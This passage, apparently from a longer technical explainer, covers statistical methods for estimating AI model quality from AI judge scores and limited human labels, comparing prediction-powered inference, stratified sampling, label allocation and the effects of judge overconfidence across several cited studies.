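This guarantee covers proportional allocation with enough labels to estimate each λ_k well. Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, derive the exact variance for a finite pool, where useless strata can slightly reduce precision. They simulated 810 scenarios with four strata and 1,000 items, and the loss of precision was very small even when the judge's errors had no pattern that the strata could capture.

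### Strata and correction remove the same variation

With proportional strata and no correction, the example pool has a variance times number of labels of

0.8 × (0.98 × 0.02) + 0.2 × (0.50 × 0.50) = 0.0657

Uniform PPI with calibrated scores has the same variance, and so the same label-saving factor of 1.56. To see why, suppose a uniform sample of 400 happens to contain 88 unsure items instead of 80. The average of the human labels is then about 0.874 instead of 0.884. PPI corrects this by adding the difference between the judge's average over the pool (0.884) and its average on the sample (0.874), while stratified sampling prevents the imbalance.

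Once stratification removes the imbalance, the correction has no further effect. In the example pool, all items within each stratum have the same score, so F_k − f̄_k is zero for both the confident and the unsure items, whichever ones the evaluator draws. Using both methods therefore gives a factor of 1.56, the same as either gives alone, rather than the 1.56 × 1.56 = 2.44 that would result if the gains multiplied.

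Real scores vary within a stratum, but not by much. If scores are spread evenly over a range, cutting that range into K equal bands leaves 1/K² of their variance inside the bands, which is 4% with five bands and 1% with ten.

In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) showed the same overlap for image classifiers. They estimated the accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, on many classification tasks. They used ten strata and took the scores from CLIP's own confidence or that of a larger version. Uniform sampling with a correction based on calibrated scores was about as precise as proportional stratified sampling without a correction. Adding the correction after stratification made almost no difference. The gain from stratifying ranged from nothing on some tasks to a factor of about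 10 on others, such as CIFAR-10.

If the scores equal the expected accuracy on each item, the best strata for proportional allocation are provably those that minimize the spread of scores within each stratum. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, is designed to minimize this spread. In that case, knowing more about the items would not improve the strata.

One practical advantage of stratifying over correcting is that strata depend mainly on the order of the scores, while a correction depends on their size. When Fogliato and colleagues calibrated CLIP's scores, the results under proportional allocation did not change. The correction with λ fixed at 1 was much more sensitive to calibration, and with uncalibrated scores it was substantially worse than human labels alone on some tasks.

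### When a separate correction weight helps

A stratum's own λ_k matters most when scores still vary within the stratum, which usually happens when the strata are based on something other than the score. Suppose half the questions in a pool are factual and half ask for advice. The evaluated model passes equally often on both types, and the judge also gives passing scores equally often on both. But the judge's scores correlate at 0.8 with human labels on the factual questions and not at all on the advice questions.

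The correlation over the whole pool is 0.4, so uniform PPI has a label-saving factor of 1/(1 − 0.16) = 1.19. Its single λ is too small for the factual questions and too large for the advice questions, where it only adds noise. With a separate λ for each group, the variance falls to 36% of the human-only variance on the factual questions and stays at 100% on the advice questions. The average is 68%, which gives a factor of 1.47. Stratifying without the PPI correction would not help here, because the model's pass rate is the same in both groups.

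### How many labels each stratum should get

Let S_k be the standard deviation of y − λ_k f in stratum k. One more label there lowers the variance by about (w_k S_k / n_k)². As with individual labeling probabilities, this figure has to be the same everywhere at the optimum, which gives

n_k = n × w_k S_k / Σ w_j S_j

This is Neyman allocation applied to the corrected label instead of the raw one, and Mozer and colleagues derive the same rule. Under this rule, the variance times the number of labels is (Σ w_k S_k)².

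The evaluator cannot measure S_k before labeling. Fisch and colleagues estimate it by treating the judge's stated probabilities as if they were true. For each item, they consider every label a human might give, weight it by the judge's probability, and calculate how much y − λ_k f would vary across the stratum. For yes/no labels, where the score f is the probability of a yes, they give a shortcut:

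S_k² ≈ (average of f(1 − f) in the stratum) + Var_k(f)

The first term is the uncertainty about individual items, and the second is the variation between items. Together they equal m_k(1 − m_k), where m_k is the judge's average score in the stratum, and Fogliato and colleagues use this simpler form. A correction with λ = 1 would remove the second term, but that term is small when a stratum covers a narrow range of scores. For scores spread evenly between 0.8 and 0.9, it adds less than 1% to the first term.

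In the example pool, the rule gives S = 0.14 for the confident stratum and 0.50 for the unsure one. Of 400 labels, 211 go to the confident items and 189 to the unsure ones, instead of 320 and 80. The margin of error falls from ±2.5 to ±2.1 points. This matches the best result from active statistical inference because all the items in each stratum are alike, so individual sampling probabilities would not reduce the margin further.

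The table separates the sources of gain in the two pools, as label-saving factors.

| Design | Example pool | Factual and advice questions |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone, uniform sampling | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPI, uniform sampling, one λ | 1.56 | 1.19 |
| Proportional strata, no correction | 1.56 | 1.00 |
| Proportional strata, separate λ_k | 1.56 | 1.47 |
| Best allocation, separate λ_k | 2.28 | 1.56 |

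Because the evaluator fixes the allocation before seeing any labels, wrong confidence figures do not bias the estimate or invalidate the interval in large samples. But they can lead the evaluator to label too many items in some strata and too few in others, and an overconfident judge can make the estimate less precise than it would be under proportional allocation.

Even when S_k is known exactly, unequal allocation often saves few labels. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) considers two strata in which the judge explains 80% and 10% of the variance in human ratings. Despite this very large difference in judge quality, unequal allocation saves at most 12.9% of the labels. In general, if the standard deviations in two strata are a and b, the largest possible saving over proportional allocation is 1 − 4ab/(a + b)². The example pool allows a saving of 32% because yes/no labels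 vary very little when nearly all of them are yes.

### Results with AI judges

Fisch and colleagues began with simulated data in which two strata of equal size held 10,000 judge scores in total, and each score equaled the human label plus a bias and some noise. When bias and noise were the same in both strata, stratified PPI did about as well as PPI with a tuned λ. When the biases differed, ordinary PPI was barely better than using human labels alone, and stratified PPI was much better than either. Opposite biases make the judge look unreliable over the whole pool even if it tracks human labels closely within each stratum. When the noise differed, stratified PPI again did better, and choosing the best allocation of human labels between the strata improved it further.

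They then used three real datasets, with ten strata of similar judge scores and 1,000 repetitions for each budget:

- Seahorse has summaries in several languages. The target was the share of one model's summaries that the source document fully supports. The judge was a version of the mT5 language model fine-tuned for this task.
- AttributedQA has answers with a supporting document. The target was the share of one system's answers that were both correct and supported. The judge was an 11-billion-parameter T5 model trained to decide whether one text follows from another.
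- Galaxy has telescope images, and the target was the share of galaxies that are spiral. The judge was an image classifier.

The table shows how much narrower the 95% intervals were than with human labels alone, at budgets where stratified PPI had the greatest advantage over PPI. Both methods used tuned correction weights. The last column follows from the other two because interval width shrinks with the square root of the number of labels.

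| Dataset | Items with human labels | PPI, uniform sampling | Stratified PPI | Implied labels saved over PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seahorse | 2,727 | 10% | 20% | 21% |
| AttributedQA | 1,000 | 20% | 30% | 23% |
| Galaxy | 16,743 | 25% | 35% | 25% |

These savings are similar to the 25% that Zrnic and Candès found for survey questions with item-level selection, though the table shows the best budgets rather than typical ones. On Seahorse, stratified PPI with 300 labels gave an interval about as wide as 600 labels did without a judge. Needing half as many labels is equivalent to getting a 29% narrower interval from the same number of labels, not 20%, so the saving seems to depend on the budget.

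Allocation based on the judge's confidence narrowed the intervals by a further 10% on Galaxy but helped less on the two language datasets. Another test compared a version of GPT-4 with Claude 2.1 on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers. The judge was Gemini Ultra, and its confidence was the share of ten sampled verdicts that favored each side. Stratification helped here too, but the confidence-based allocation became less effective at larger budgets because Gemini's confidence was poorly calibrated.

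None of these experiments used stratification without correction, so they do not show how much the correction weights contributed. Liu, Zou and colleagues later tested this and found that, once items were divided into ten strata, even the best linear correction removed only 1 to 5% of the remaining squared error.

### Results on student essays

Mozer and colleagues had ChatGPT score two sets of essays that humans had already scored in full. The first set was 5,294 essays by young children in a trial of a reading program, and the goal was to estimate the program's effect on writing quality. They divided the essays in each arm of the trial into quarters by ChatGPT's score. The second set was 25,996 essays by older students, and the goal was to estimate the average score. They divided these essays into eight strata by ChatGPT's score and essay length. In both cases they revealed 30% of the human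 scores.

The table shows the variance of each estimate relative to having humans score every essay.

| Design | Children's essays | Older students' essays |
|---|---|---|
| Human scores alone, uniform sampling | 3.28 | 3.31 |
| PPI, uniform sampling, λ = 1 | 2.91 | 2.55 |
| Proportional strata, λ = 1 | 2.44 | 1.93 |
| Best allocation, λ = 1 | 2.35 | 1.88 |

Strata helped because ChatGPT's bias grew with its score. In the trial's control group, it scored the lowest quarter 0.46 points too high and the highest quarter 1.75 points too high. A tuned λ also corrects for this pattern, but Mozer and colleagues fixed λ at 1. ChatGPT's correlation with the human scores on the children's essays was 0.61, so the best single λ would have brought the 2.91 down to about 2.5 without strata. As in the example pool, a better correction would have achieved most of what the strata gained on this dataset. On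 the older students' essays, where the correlation was 0.67, a tuned λ would have reached only about 2.3. The strata did better than that, probably because they also used essay length, which a correction based on the score alone ignores.

The best allocation added little benefit, even though it used the true variances from the full set of human scores. On the children's essays, ChatGPT's errors were about equally variable in every stratum. On the older students' essays, the error variance differed more between strata, from 0.26 to 0.64, but the stratum with the highest variance held only about 2% of the essays, so extra labels there could not help much. Based on the published variances, unequal allocation could have reduced the sampling part of the variance by less than 2% on either dataset. The slightly larger drops in the table come from single samples and are probably partly due to chance.

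Mozer and colleagues therefore recommend proportional allocation as the default. Their advice fits rating scales better than pass/fail labels. On a rating scale, human scores can vary as much among good essays as among bad ones. Pass/fail labels vary much less when almost every item passes. Unequal allocation therefore helps more when the judge correctly identifies a large group of near-certain items, as in the example pool.

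### Strata compared with individual probabilities

Grouping items loses a little information because every item in a stratum has the same chance of a label. The table gives label-saving factors for the stratified human mean with equal-width strata, assuming the judge's calibrated scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The last row gives the limit when every item has its own score, which is PPI under uniform sampling in the first column and active inference with the best probabilities in the second.

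| Number of strata | Proportional or uniform | Neyman or best probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| 10 | 1.49 | 1.59 |
| No grouping | 1.50 | 1.62 |

Ten strata come within 2% of the best individual probabilities. For this reason, Fogliato and colleagues left item-level probabilities out of their study.

In exchange for that small loss, stratified sampling fixes the number of labels in total and in each stratum, unlike independent coin flips. This makes it insensitive to a constant bias. If the judge is 0.3 too harsh on every item in a stratum, S_k doesn't change and the stratum gets no extra labels, because a few labels are enough to measure a constant error. The active rule gives that stratum more labels because it responds to the judge's total squared error.

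Strata also limit the error that a single bad score can cause. An item that the judge scores at 0.999 has the same weight as every other item scored above, say, 0.9, rather than an enormous weight of its own.

In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a smaller model instead of a judge. The smaller model answered each test question ten times, and they treated disagreement among its answers as a sign of difficulty. Setting each question's sampling probability from this disagreement was no better than uniform sampling on any of four benchmarks. They attribute this to large weights on questions that the smaller model answered consistently but the evaluated model got wrong. Using the same disagreement to form five strata, with unequal allocation and no correction, saved 15 to 28% of the labels.

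The paper's allocation rule adds 0.75 to each stratum's estimated standard deviation. Because the standard deviation of yes/no labels is at most 0.5, this pulls the allocation strongly toward proportional and keeps the easiest stratum from getting almost no labels. On a cleaned version of the MMLU benchmark, proportional allocation cut the squared error by 9% compared with uniform sampling, and the adjusted allocation cut it by 16%. Allocating by the true standard deviations would have cut it by 17%.

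The number of strata made less difference. Averaged over budgets from 50 to 800 labels, the squared error was 88.5% of that of uniform sampling with two strata, 85.8% with three, 83.7% with five and 85.5% with eight. The differences among three, five and eight strata are within the noise of the experiment. At 100 labels, for example, the approximate allocation had a lower error than the ideal one, probably by chance.

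A small budget limits the number of strata more than the theory suggests. The stratified human mean needs at least one label per stratum, and two per stratum to estimate its variance. Fitting a separate correction weight λ_k in each stratum takes many more. Arawjo's software requires 15 labels for a single PPI estimate, so by that standard ten strata would need 150. In one pool, Liu, Zou and colleagues split each of four task types into ten strata. With a budget of 100 labels, 30 of the 40 strata got only two labels each, and five strata per task type worked better. Fisch and colleagues' guarantees also assume that the number of strata stays fixed as the number of labels grows.

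Equal-sized strata are not always possible, since many judges give most items one of a few scores. A natural solution is to make each common score its own stratum, but the strata can then differ greatly in size. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns against giving such strata equal numbers of labels, because labels then go to small strata instead of the ones that contain most of the items.

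Giving each item its own probability of being labeled is more flexible than stratifying when the judge learns from new labels as they arrive, because a stratified design fixes its groups in advance. Individual probabilities also work better for estimating regression coefficients, because a few groups cannot easily capture how much each item affects the coefficient.

Both approaches require the evaluator to choose the items before humans label them. If humans have already labeled a uniform sample, Fogliato and colleagues recommend using the judge's scores to correct the estimate instead. With calibrated scores, this correction provides nearly all of the gain from proportional strata, but not the gain from unequal allocation.

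## How much does selection save over uniform sampling?

Published savings from choosing which items humans label are hard to compare because most studies change the sampling and the estimator together, and their baselines differ. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu and colleagues vary one thing at a time, with the same pool, judge's scores and label budget. Sampling from strata of similar judge scores cut the squared error by 7 to 38% on comparisons of chatbot responses and by 32 to 66% on question answering. Correcting the estimate with the judge's scores afterwards added almost nothing. Giving some strata extra labels helped a lot on some pools but made the estimates worse on others.

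### How the comparison works

The experiment uses fully labeled evaluations but hides the labels, and each method may request labels for a quarter of the items. A method's error is the squared difference between its estimate and the true mean, averaged over repeated draws. Liu and colleagues compute this average exactly from the full labels for designs fixed in advance, and simulate 10,000 draws for methods that fit something to the labels they collect.

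They use four datasets:

- AlpacaFarm has 648 pairs of responses. The human label is the share of votes, nearly always out of four, that favor one of the two.
- Chatbot Arena has 2,870 contests between a GPT-4 model and another model, with a win scored as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. One target is the average score. A second is how much better GPT-4 models do against Claude models than against GPT-3.5 models, which uses 1,247 of the contests.
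- HelpSteer3 has 2,017 pairs of responses to coding, science, multilingual and general tasks. Its publishers filtered out cases of high disagreement among raters before releasing it.
- AttributedQA is the set of 19 question-answering systems from the first section. All of them answered the same 1,000 questions, and a majority of five raters decided each label.

Two open-weight models judge the response pairs. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B supplies its output probabilities for win, tie and loss, and Qwen3.8-27B writes its own estimates of them in its answer. The score is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a tie. Judges can favor whichever response comes first, so each judge scores every pair in both orders, and the final score is the average. For AttributedQA, the judge is AutoAIS, an automatic scorer whose results came with the dataset.

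The reference design is the stratified human mean with proportional allocation. It divides the items into ten strata by judge score, separately for each task type or opponent family where the dataset has them. The table shows how the squared error changes when the evaluator removes the strata, adds a correction or reallocates the labels. The ranges in the first four rows cover the two judges.

| Pool | Human labels | No score strata | Best possible linear correction | Allocation by judge uncertainty |
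|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 162 | +22.5% to +40.4% | −1.3% to −3.5% | −0.4% to +2.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, average | 717 | +7.2% to +16.3% | −1.0% to −1.4% | −0.2% to +3.9% |
| Chatbot Arena, difference | 311 | +7.1% to +15.9% | −1.6% to −2.2% | +0.3% to +2.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | 504 | +42.4% to +62.2% | −1.5% to −3.3% | −3.0% to −7.1% |
| AttributedQA, 19 systems | 250 each | +48% to +196% | −1.5% to −5.3% | −49.5% to +71.7% |

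### Most of the gain comes from the strata

Sampling uniformly instead of within score strata makes the error 1.07 to 1.62 times as large on the preference pools and up to 2.96 times as large on AttributedQA. These ratios are the label-saving factors of the stratified human mean, but they slightly overstate the labels saved here, because a quarter of each pool is labeled and sampling error shrinks faster as a sample approaches the whole pool. On HelpSteer3 with Qwen's scores, where the factor is 1.62, about 344 stratified labels match 504 uniform ones, a saving of 32%. The same factor would save 38% in a very large pool. In the best AttributedQA case, 101 stratified labels match 250 uniform ones, while on Chatbot Arena with Mistral's scores, about 680 match 717.

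To check that the improvement came from the judge's information, Liu and colleagues shuffled the scores among the items 100 times and formed new strata each time. The error with strata based on shuffled scores was within 0.2% of the error without stratification.

Chatbot Arena probably gains least from selection because each label is one user's verdict on one conversation. Much of the variation in these labels is personal taste, which no judge can predict from the text. AlpacaFarm averages several votes and HelpSteer3 excludes the most disputed cases, so both have less of this noise.

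The choice of judge also mattered. On every preference target, stratifying by Qwen's scores gave 8 to 13% less error than stratifying by Mistral's, a larger reduction than any correction or reallocation achieved on those pools. The two judges' ratios can be compared directly because the error without strata doesn't depend on the judge.

### Correction after stratification

On the preference pools, stratification and a fitted correction remove nearly all the same error. The correction gained 5 to 38% without strata, almost exactly what the strata gained without a correction. After stratification, even the best fixed weights, calculated from every human label in the pool, removed only 1.00 to 5.27% of the remaining error.

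An evaluator has to estimate those weights from the labeled items, and noise in the estimates can add more error than the correction removes. Using one shared weight per task group raised the error on all eight combinations of preference target and judge, by at most 1%. On AttributedQA, the effect ranged from a 3.1% decrease in error to a 1.0% increase. Using a separate weight in every stratum, as in stratified PPI, raised the error on all eight preference combinations by 3 to 9%. With only 5% of each pool labeled, it raised the error by 30 to 106%. Restricting each weight to between 0 and 1 prevented nearly all the harm at the larger budget. Corrections that let the relationship between scores and labels curve did no better after stratification.

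These results suggest that stratified PPI owed most of its advantage over ordinary PPI in Fisch and colleagues' tests to the strata.

### Extra labels for uncertain strata

Reallocating labels has more potential because it depends on where human labels vary around their average, whereas strata and corrections depend on where that average differs. A judge that is certain of a tie and a judge that expects a win or a loss with equal probability both give a score of 0.5, but the predicted variance is 0 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. Liu and colleagues therefore calculate each stratum's expected variation from the judge's full set of probabilities.

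Allocation by this measure reduced the error for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems. The median change was a 4.6% reduction, but the changes ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. The largest increase was for a system whose answers AutoAIS often approved with near certainty when humans did not. The largest reduction was for RTR-2. In the lowest five of its ten strata, all the human labels were the same, so extra labels there added no information. Moving most of those labels to the other five strata nearly halved the error. Part of this reduction comes from labeling a quarter of the pool. In a much larger pool, the same split of labels across strata would reduce the error by about 37%.

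Selection could reduce the error much less on preference pools. On AlpacaFarm and Chatbot Arena, even an allocation based on all the human labels would have cut the error by only 1.0 to 3.3%, and allocating by the judges' uncertainty achieved almost none of that reduction. People disagree about responses at every level of the judge's score, so it is risky to give any stratum very few labels. On HelpSteer3 with Qwen's scores, the ideal allocation would have cut the error by 11.1%, and allocating by the judge's uncertainty cut it by 7.1%.

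### The baseline decides the verdict

How good active methods look depends on the comparison. Liu and colleagues tested two of them on AttributedQA with a budget of 250 labels per system. One was the robust method from *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, which uses 32 of the labels in a pilot to decide how much to trust the judge's uncertainty. The other was a version of active inference that stops when the budget runs out.

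The uniform control used the same pilot and estimator as the robust method but gave all remaining items an equal chance of selection. The robust method had a lower error than this control for 18 of the 19 systems, with a median reduction of 13%. Compared with the proportional stratified human mean, it had a lower error for only 4 systems, and its median error was 5% higher. Capped active inference had a lower error than the stratified mean for 7 systems, but its median error was 7% higher. Adjusting for the number of labels each method actually used did not change either count.

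Both comparisons are valid. Comparing with the uniform control shows that choosing items by uncertainty helps within the robust method. Comparing with the stratified mean shows whether the whole procedure is better than a simpler use of the same scores. Dividing one set of results by the other shows that the uniform control itself had 12 to 32% more error than the stratified mean. The control fixes λ at 1, draws items by independent coin flips and gives the pilot labels little weight, so selection had to offset that extra error before the procedure could beat the stratified mean.

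On the preference pools, the robust method had 6 to 32% more error than the stratified mean. On AlpacaFarm and Chatbot Arena, its error was within 1% of that of its own uniform control. Capped active inference beat the stratified mean only on HelpSteer3 with Qwen's scores, where its error was about 1% lower.

Liu and colleagues also tried choosing items individually within each stratum, using weights from active testing and allocating labels to strata proportionally. Compared with uniform sampling within strata, this changed the error by −5% to +1% on AttributedQA and by −1% to +2% on the preference pools. Stratifying had already captured most of the benefit the scores could bring to sampling.

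The table shows how much the choice of baseline alone can change the reported saving. It compares one design with four baselines on the example pool. The design is active inference with half of its probability spread uniformly, and its variance multiplied by the number of labels is 0.0456.

| Baseline on the example pool | Variance × number of labels | Reduction from active inference |
|---|---|---|
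| Human labels chosen by coin flips, total divided by the expected number | 0.884 | 95% |
| Average of uniformly drawn human labels | 0.1025 | 56% |
| Proportional strata, no correction | 0.0657 | 31% |
| Same strata, best allocation | 0.0449 | −1% |

Many published comparisons include only the weaker baselines. Wu and colleagues, for example, did not compare against a stratified human mean. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the compute that active testing needs enough to make it practical for language models. They used a small model, prompted with a few examples and never updated, to guide the choice of items. They report much more accurate evaluations than with randomly chosen items. Forming strata from the small model's predictions would also take little compute, and the comparison with random items does not show how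 much of the improvement stratification would provide.

### A test on AI agents

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) describes GLIDE, an open-source library that implements PPI, stratified PPI and active inference. The paper reports a test of GLIDE on R-Judge, a set of 568 conversations between users and AI agents that experts had labeled as safe or risky. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged 65.5% of the conversations as risky, while the experts flagged 52.5%. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts' labels was 0.59.

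Each method used 100 expert labels, and the baseline was the average of 100 labels drawn uniformly. The last column shows how many uniformly drawn labels would give a 90% interval of the same width without a judge.

| Method | Average width of 90% interval | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 16.4 points | 100 |
| PPI with tuned λ, uniform sampling | 13.7 points | 143 |
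| Active inference | 13.5 points | 148 |
| Stratified PPI, by application domain | 13.1 points | 157 |

Most of the gain came from using the judge at all. Compared with PPI with uniform sampling, active inference was equivalent to having about 3% more labels, and stratified PPI about 10% more. Active inference fairly strongly favored conversations the judge was unsure about. In the code that accompanies the paper, GLIDE's *Case Study*, a conversation that the judge rated 5 out of 10 for confidence was six times as likely to be labeled as one rated 10. Active inference's small gain despite this preference suggests that the judge's stated confidence only weakly predicted its errors.

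The experiment did not include a stratified human mean, but its result can be estimated from the figures. For a yes/no verdict, proportional sampling from two strata, one for each verdict, removes the same variation as PPI with the best λ, so it would have been worth about 143 labels with no correction. Martinon and colleagues instead stratified by five application domains, such as finance and programming. These contain information that the verdict does not, which may explain why stratified PPI did better. But that design also used unequal allocation and a separate λ in each domain, so the test doesn't show which part helped. It had only about 20 labels per domain, and the library's guideline is at least 50.

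### Filtering the judge's scores

*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) selects which judge scores to use instead of which items humans label. Its method, filtered PPI, keeps uniform sampling but applies the correction only to items in a chosen region and sets the judge's score to zero elsewhere. The estimate stays unbiased if the region is fixed in advance, because the same filter applies to labeled and unlabeled items.

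Filtering helps when a judge is informative on some items and misleading on others, because the two can cancel in the overall correlation. In one of their simulations, four kinds of item are equally common. The average human scores for the four kinds are −2, −1, 5 and 10, with random noise of variance 1, and the predictor gives them −1, 1, −1 and 1. The predictor is in the right direction for the first and last kinds, which lie below and above the overall average of 3, and in the wrong direction for the other two. With a very large pool, the variance times number of labels is

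- 24.5 for human labels alone
- 22.3 for PPI with the best λ
- 6.5 for filtered PPI, which keeps only the first and last kinds

Filtered PPI looks more than three times as efficient as PPI, but an evaluator who can tell which kinds of item to keep can also sample each kind separately. The stratified human mean over the four kinds doesn't use the predictor, and its variance multiplied by the number of labels is 1.0. Filtering is therefore most useful when the labels already exist, or when there are too many relevant features to form strata.

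Xu and Sun also applied the method to human preferences between chatbots, with GPT-5.2 as the judge, which agreed with 68.34% of the preferences. They report that filtering substantially reduces the number of labels needed, but both of their baselines, PPI with a tuned λ and human labels alone, sample uniformly without strata.

### Selecting items to measure the judge itself

An evaluator may want to measure a judge's reliability rather than a model's quality. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing items for this purpose with random sampling. They estimated the intraclass correlation, which measures how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between texts rather than disagreement between the judge and the human raters. The best method improved the precision of this estimate by up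 to 41%. A poster by Unell and colleagues identifies the best method as cluster sampling, which spreads the labels over groups of similar texts, and reports an improvement of up to 31% at small budgets. Both figures are best cases, and neither implies a similar reduction in the labels needed to estimate a model's average score.

A follow-up paper, *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), uses other AI models to check whether a sample is representative. The method draws 20 random subsets of the pool and measures how well the judge's scores correlate with those of several other models in each subset. Humans then label the subset whose correlations are closest to those over the whole pool.

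With budgets of 5 to 50 labels out of 300 texts, the method had 18.7% less error than random sampling on average and needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. The gain was largest at the smallest budgets. On one medical dataset, the method needed 25 expert labels to match the accuracy of 50 randomly sampled ones, which would save $1,041.67 at five minutes per label and $500 an hour. The method had lower average error than random sampling in 84% of the combinations of dataset, judge, budget and reliability measure, but in individual draws it was closer to the truth only 54% of the time. Its advantage therefore seems to come mostly from avoiding the occasional very unrepresentative sample, which is also how stratified sampling helps.

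Metric Match also beat stratified sampling, but the version tested differed from the one Liu and colleagues recommend. It took equal numbers of texts from each level of the judge's score and did not reweight them, so rare scores had too much influence on the estimate.

### What predicts a large gain

Selection saves the most when the uncertainty is concentrated in a minority of items and the judge's scores identify those items. In the example pool, a fifth of the items are hard, with a pass rate of 50%, and the judge flags all of them. If it flagged only half of them and gave every other item the same high score, the flagged stratum would hold 10% of the pool. The other 90% would include the remaining hard items, so its pass rate would be 92.7% and its standard deviation would rise from 0.14 to 0.26.

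| Design on the example pool | Judge flags all hard items | Judge flags half of them |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional strata, label-saving factor | 1.56 | 1.19 |
| Best allocation, label-saving factor | 2.28 | 1.27 |
| Error removed by the best allocation | 32% | 6% |

Both columns are for the same evaluated model, with calibrated scores. Missing half of the hard items removes most of the benefit of stratification and nearly all the benefit of unequal allocation.

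Selection also saves less when the budget is small relative to the number of strata. On HelpSteer3 with Qwen's scores, allocation by uncertainty cut the error by 7.1% with 504 labels but by only 2.6% with 100. Each of the 40 strata needs at least two labels, which leaves only 20 of the 100 to allocate by uncertainty. For RTR-2, the gain fell from 49.5% with 250 labels to 29% with 50.

Proportional strata work much better. On AttributedQA, ten strata cut the error by 32 to 66% even with 50 labels per system. Two strata cut it by 16 to 62%, so a small evaluation can get much of the benefit by just separating high scores from low ones.

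For a team without relevant past labels, Liu and colleagues recommend starting with five to ten proportional strata, or fewer when the budget is small, and reporting the stratified human mean. If past labels exist, they suggest replaying the old evaluation to see whether a correction or a different allocation would have helped. This test becomes less reliable the more the old evaluation differs from the new one. The 19 AttributedQA systems answered the same questions and were scored by the same automatic judge, yet the same allocation rule nearly halved the error for one system and raised it by more than 70% for another.

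## What happens when the judge's confidence is wrong?

An overconfident judge can make the estimate less precise than one based on human labels alone, though the estimate stays unbiased. The evaluator labels very few of the items that the judge scores confidently, so each of those labels represents hundreds of items. If some of the confident scores are wrong, the estimate depends on whether the small sample includes a mistake. Current judges are often overconfident, and only some of their errors come with low confidence. Choosing half of the items to label uniformly at random prevents most of the damage and has little downside.

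### How overconfidence raises the variance

In the example pool, the judge is confident on 80% of the items, and the evaluated model is wrong on 2% of those. The best rule gives this group 53% of the labels. Suppose the judge reports a probability of 0.99996 for these items instead of 0.98. An evaluator who follows the square-root rule then gives the group only about 5% of the labels. If the evaluator uses the stratified human mean, the variance times the number of labels is

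0.8² × 0.0196/0.05 + 0.2² × 0.25/0.95 = 0.2509 + 0.0105 = 0.261

With human labels alone, the variance is 0.1025, so the label-saving factor is 0.39. An evaluation with 400 labels is therefore only as precise as one with 157 uniformly drawn labels and no judge. Active inference is about as imprecise, with a variance of 0.267 when the overconfident scores also enter the estimate. Under the rule 2 × min(p, 1 − p), a much smaller overstatement has the same effect. If the judge reports 0.993 instead of 0.98, the group's share falls to 5%.

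With 10,000 items and 400 labels, humans check 20 of the 8,000 confident items. Each of those items had a 0.25% chance of being labeled and gets a weight of 400, so each mistake found lowers the estimate by 4 points. In two thirds of evaluations, humans find no mistake among the 20, so the estimate is about 0.900 and the evaluator sees no reason in the labels to doubt the judge. In 27%, they find one mistake, and the estimate is about 0.860. In 6%, they find two or more, and the estimate is 0.820 or lower. The estimates average to the true score of 0.884, but any single one is likely to be well off.

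| Share of labels on confident items | Variance × number of labels | Label-saving factor |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (uniform or proportional) | 0.0657 | 1.56 |
| 53% (best) | 0.0449 | 2.28 |
| 24% | 0.0657 | 1.56 |
| 14% | 0.1025 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.261 | 0.39 |
| 1% | 1.26 | 0.08 |

The confident group's part of the variance is inversely proportional to its share of the labels, so giving this group too few labels can increase the variance without limit. Giving it moderately too many loses at most the gain from selection, because at worst the design returns to proportional sampling.

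### The "Post + reranking" system

The same thing caused the largest increase in error that Liu and colleagues found on AttributedQA. The automatic scorer, AutoAIS, gave scores of almost 1 to the top tenth of answers from the system "Post + reranking", but human raters found only 77% of those answers supported by their evidence. The human labels in that stratum had a standard deviation of 0.42, not far below the maximum of about 0.5 for yes/no labels. The scores implied almost no variation, so the allocation rule cut the stratum's quota from 25 labels to 5.

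The stratum has 100 answers, so its contribution to the squared error is proportional to 1/n − 1/100, where n is its number of labels. Cutting n from 25 to 5 raises that figure more than sixfold, from 0.03 to 0.19. The 20 labels made the estimates in other strata more precise, but not by enough to offset the loss, and the total squared error rose by 71.7%. Liu and colleagues required at least two labels in every stratum, but that minimum was too low to help.

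The second-largest increase, 51.3%, was for "RTR + reranking", and no other system's error rose by more than 9.2%. The two systems with the largest increases both rerank candidates before giving a result. Reranking may favor candidates that look convincing to an automatic scorer, which would make a high score less informative, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

### Making the confidence sharper or softer

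Liu and colleagues also changed the judges' confidence deliberately. They raised each predicted probability to the power 1/T, where T is a temperature, and rescaled the results to add up to 1. A T of 0.5 sharpens the probabilities, turning 0.8 into 0.94, while a T of 2 softens them, turning 0.8 into 0.67. The strata, the human labels and the estimator stayed the same, so only the allocation changed. The test covered 27 settings, made up of the 19 question-answering systems and eight combinations of preference target and judge.

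Sharper confidence increased the squared error in 26 of the 27 settings. Softer confidence reduced it in 20 and moved the allocation closer to proportional in 25. The pattern is very lopsided, although the settings share data and so are not independent confirmations.

This is partly because sharpening is riskier than softening, even for a perfectly calibrated judge. In the example pool, a temperature of 0.5 turns the confident score of 0.98 into 0.9996, and the label-saving factor falls from 2.28 to 1.01. A temperature of 2 turns the same score into 0.875, and the factor falls only to 1.91. Since softening helped in most of the real settings, the judges' original confidence was probably too extreme for allocating labels.

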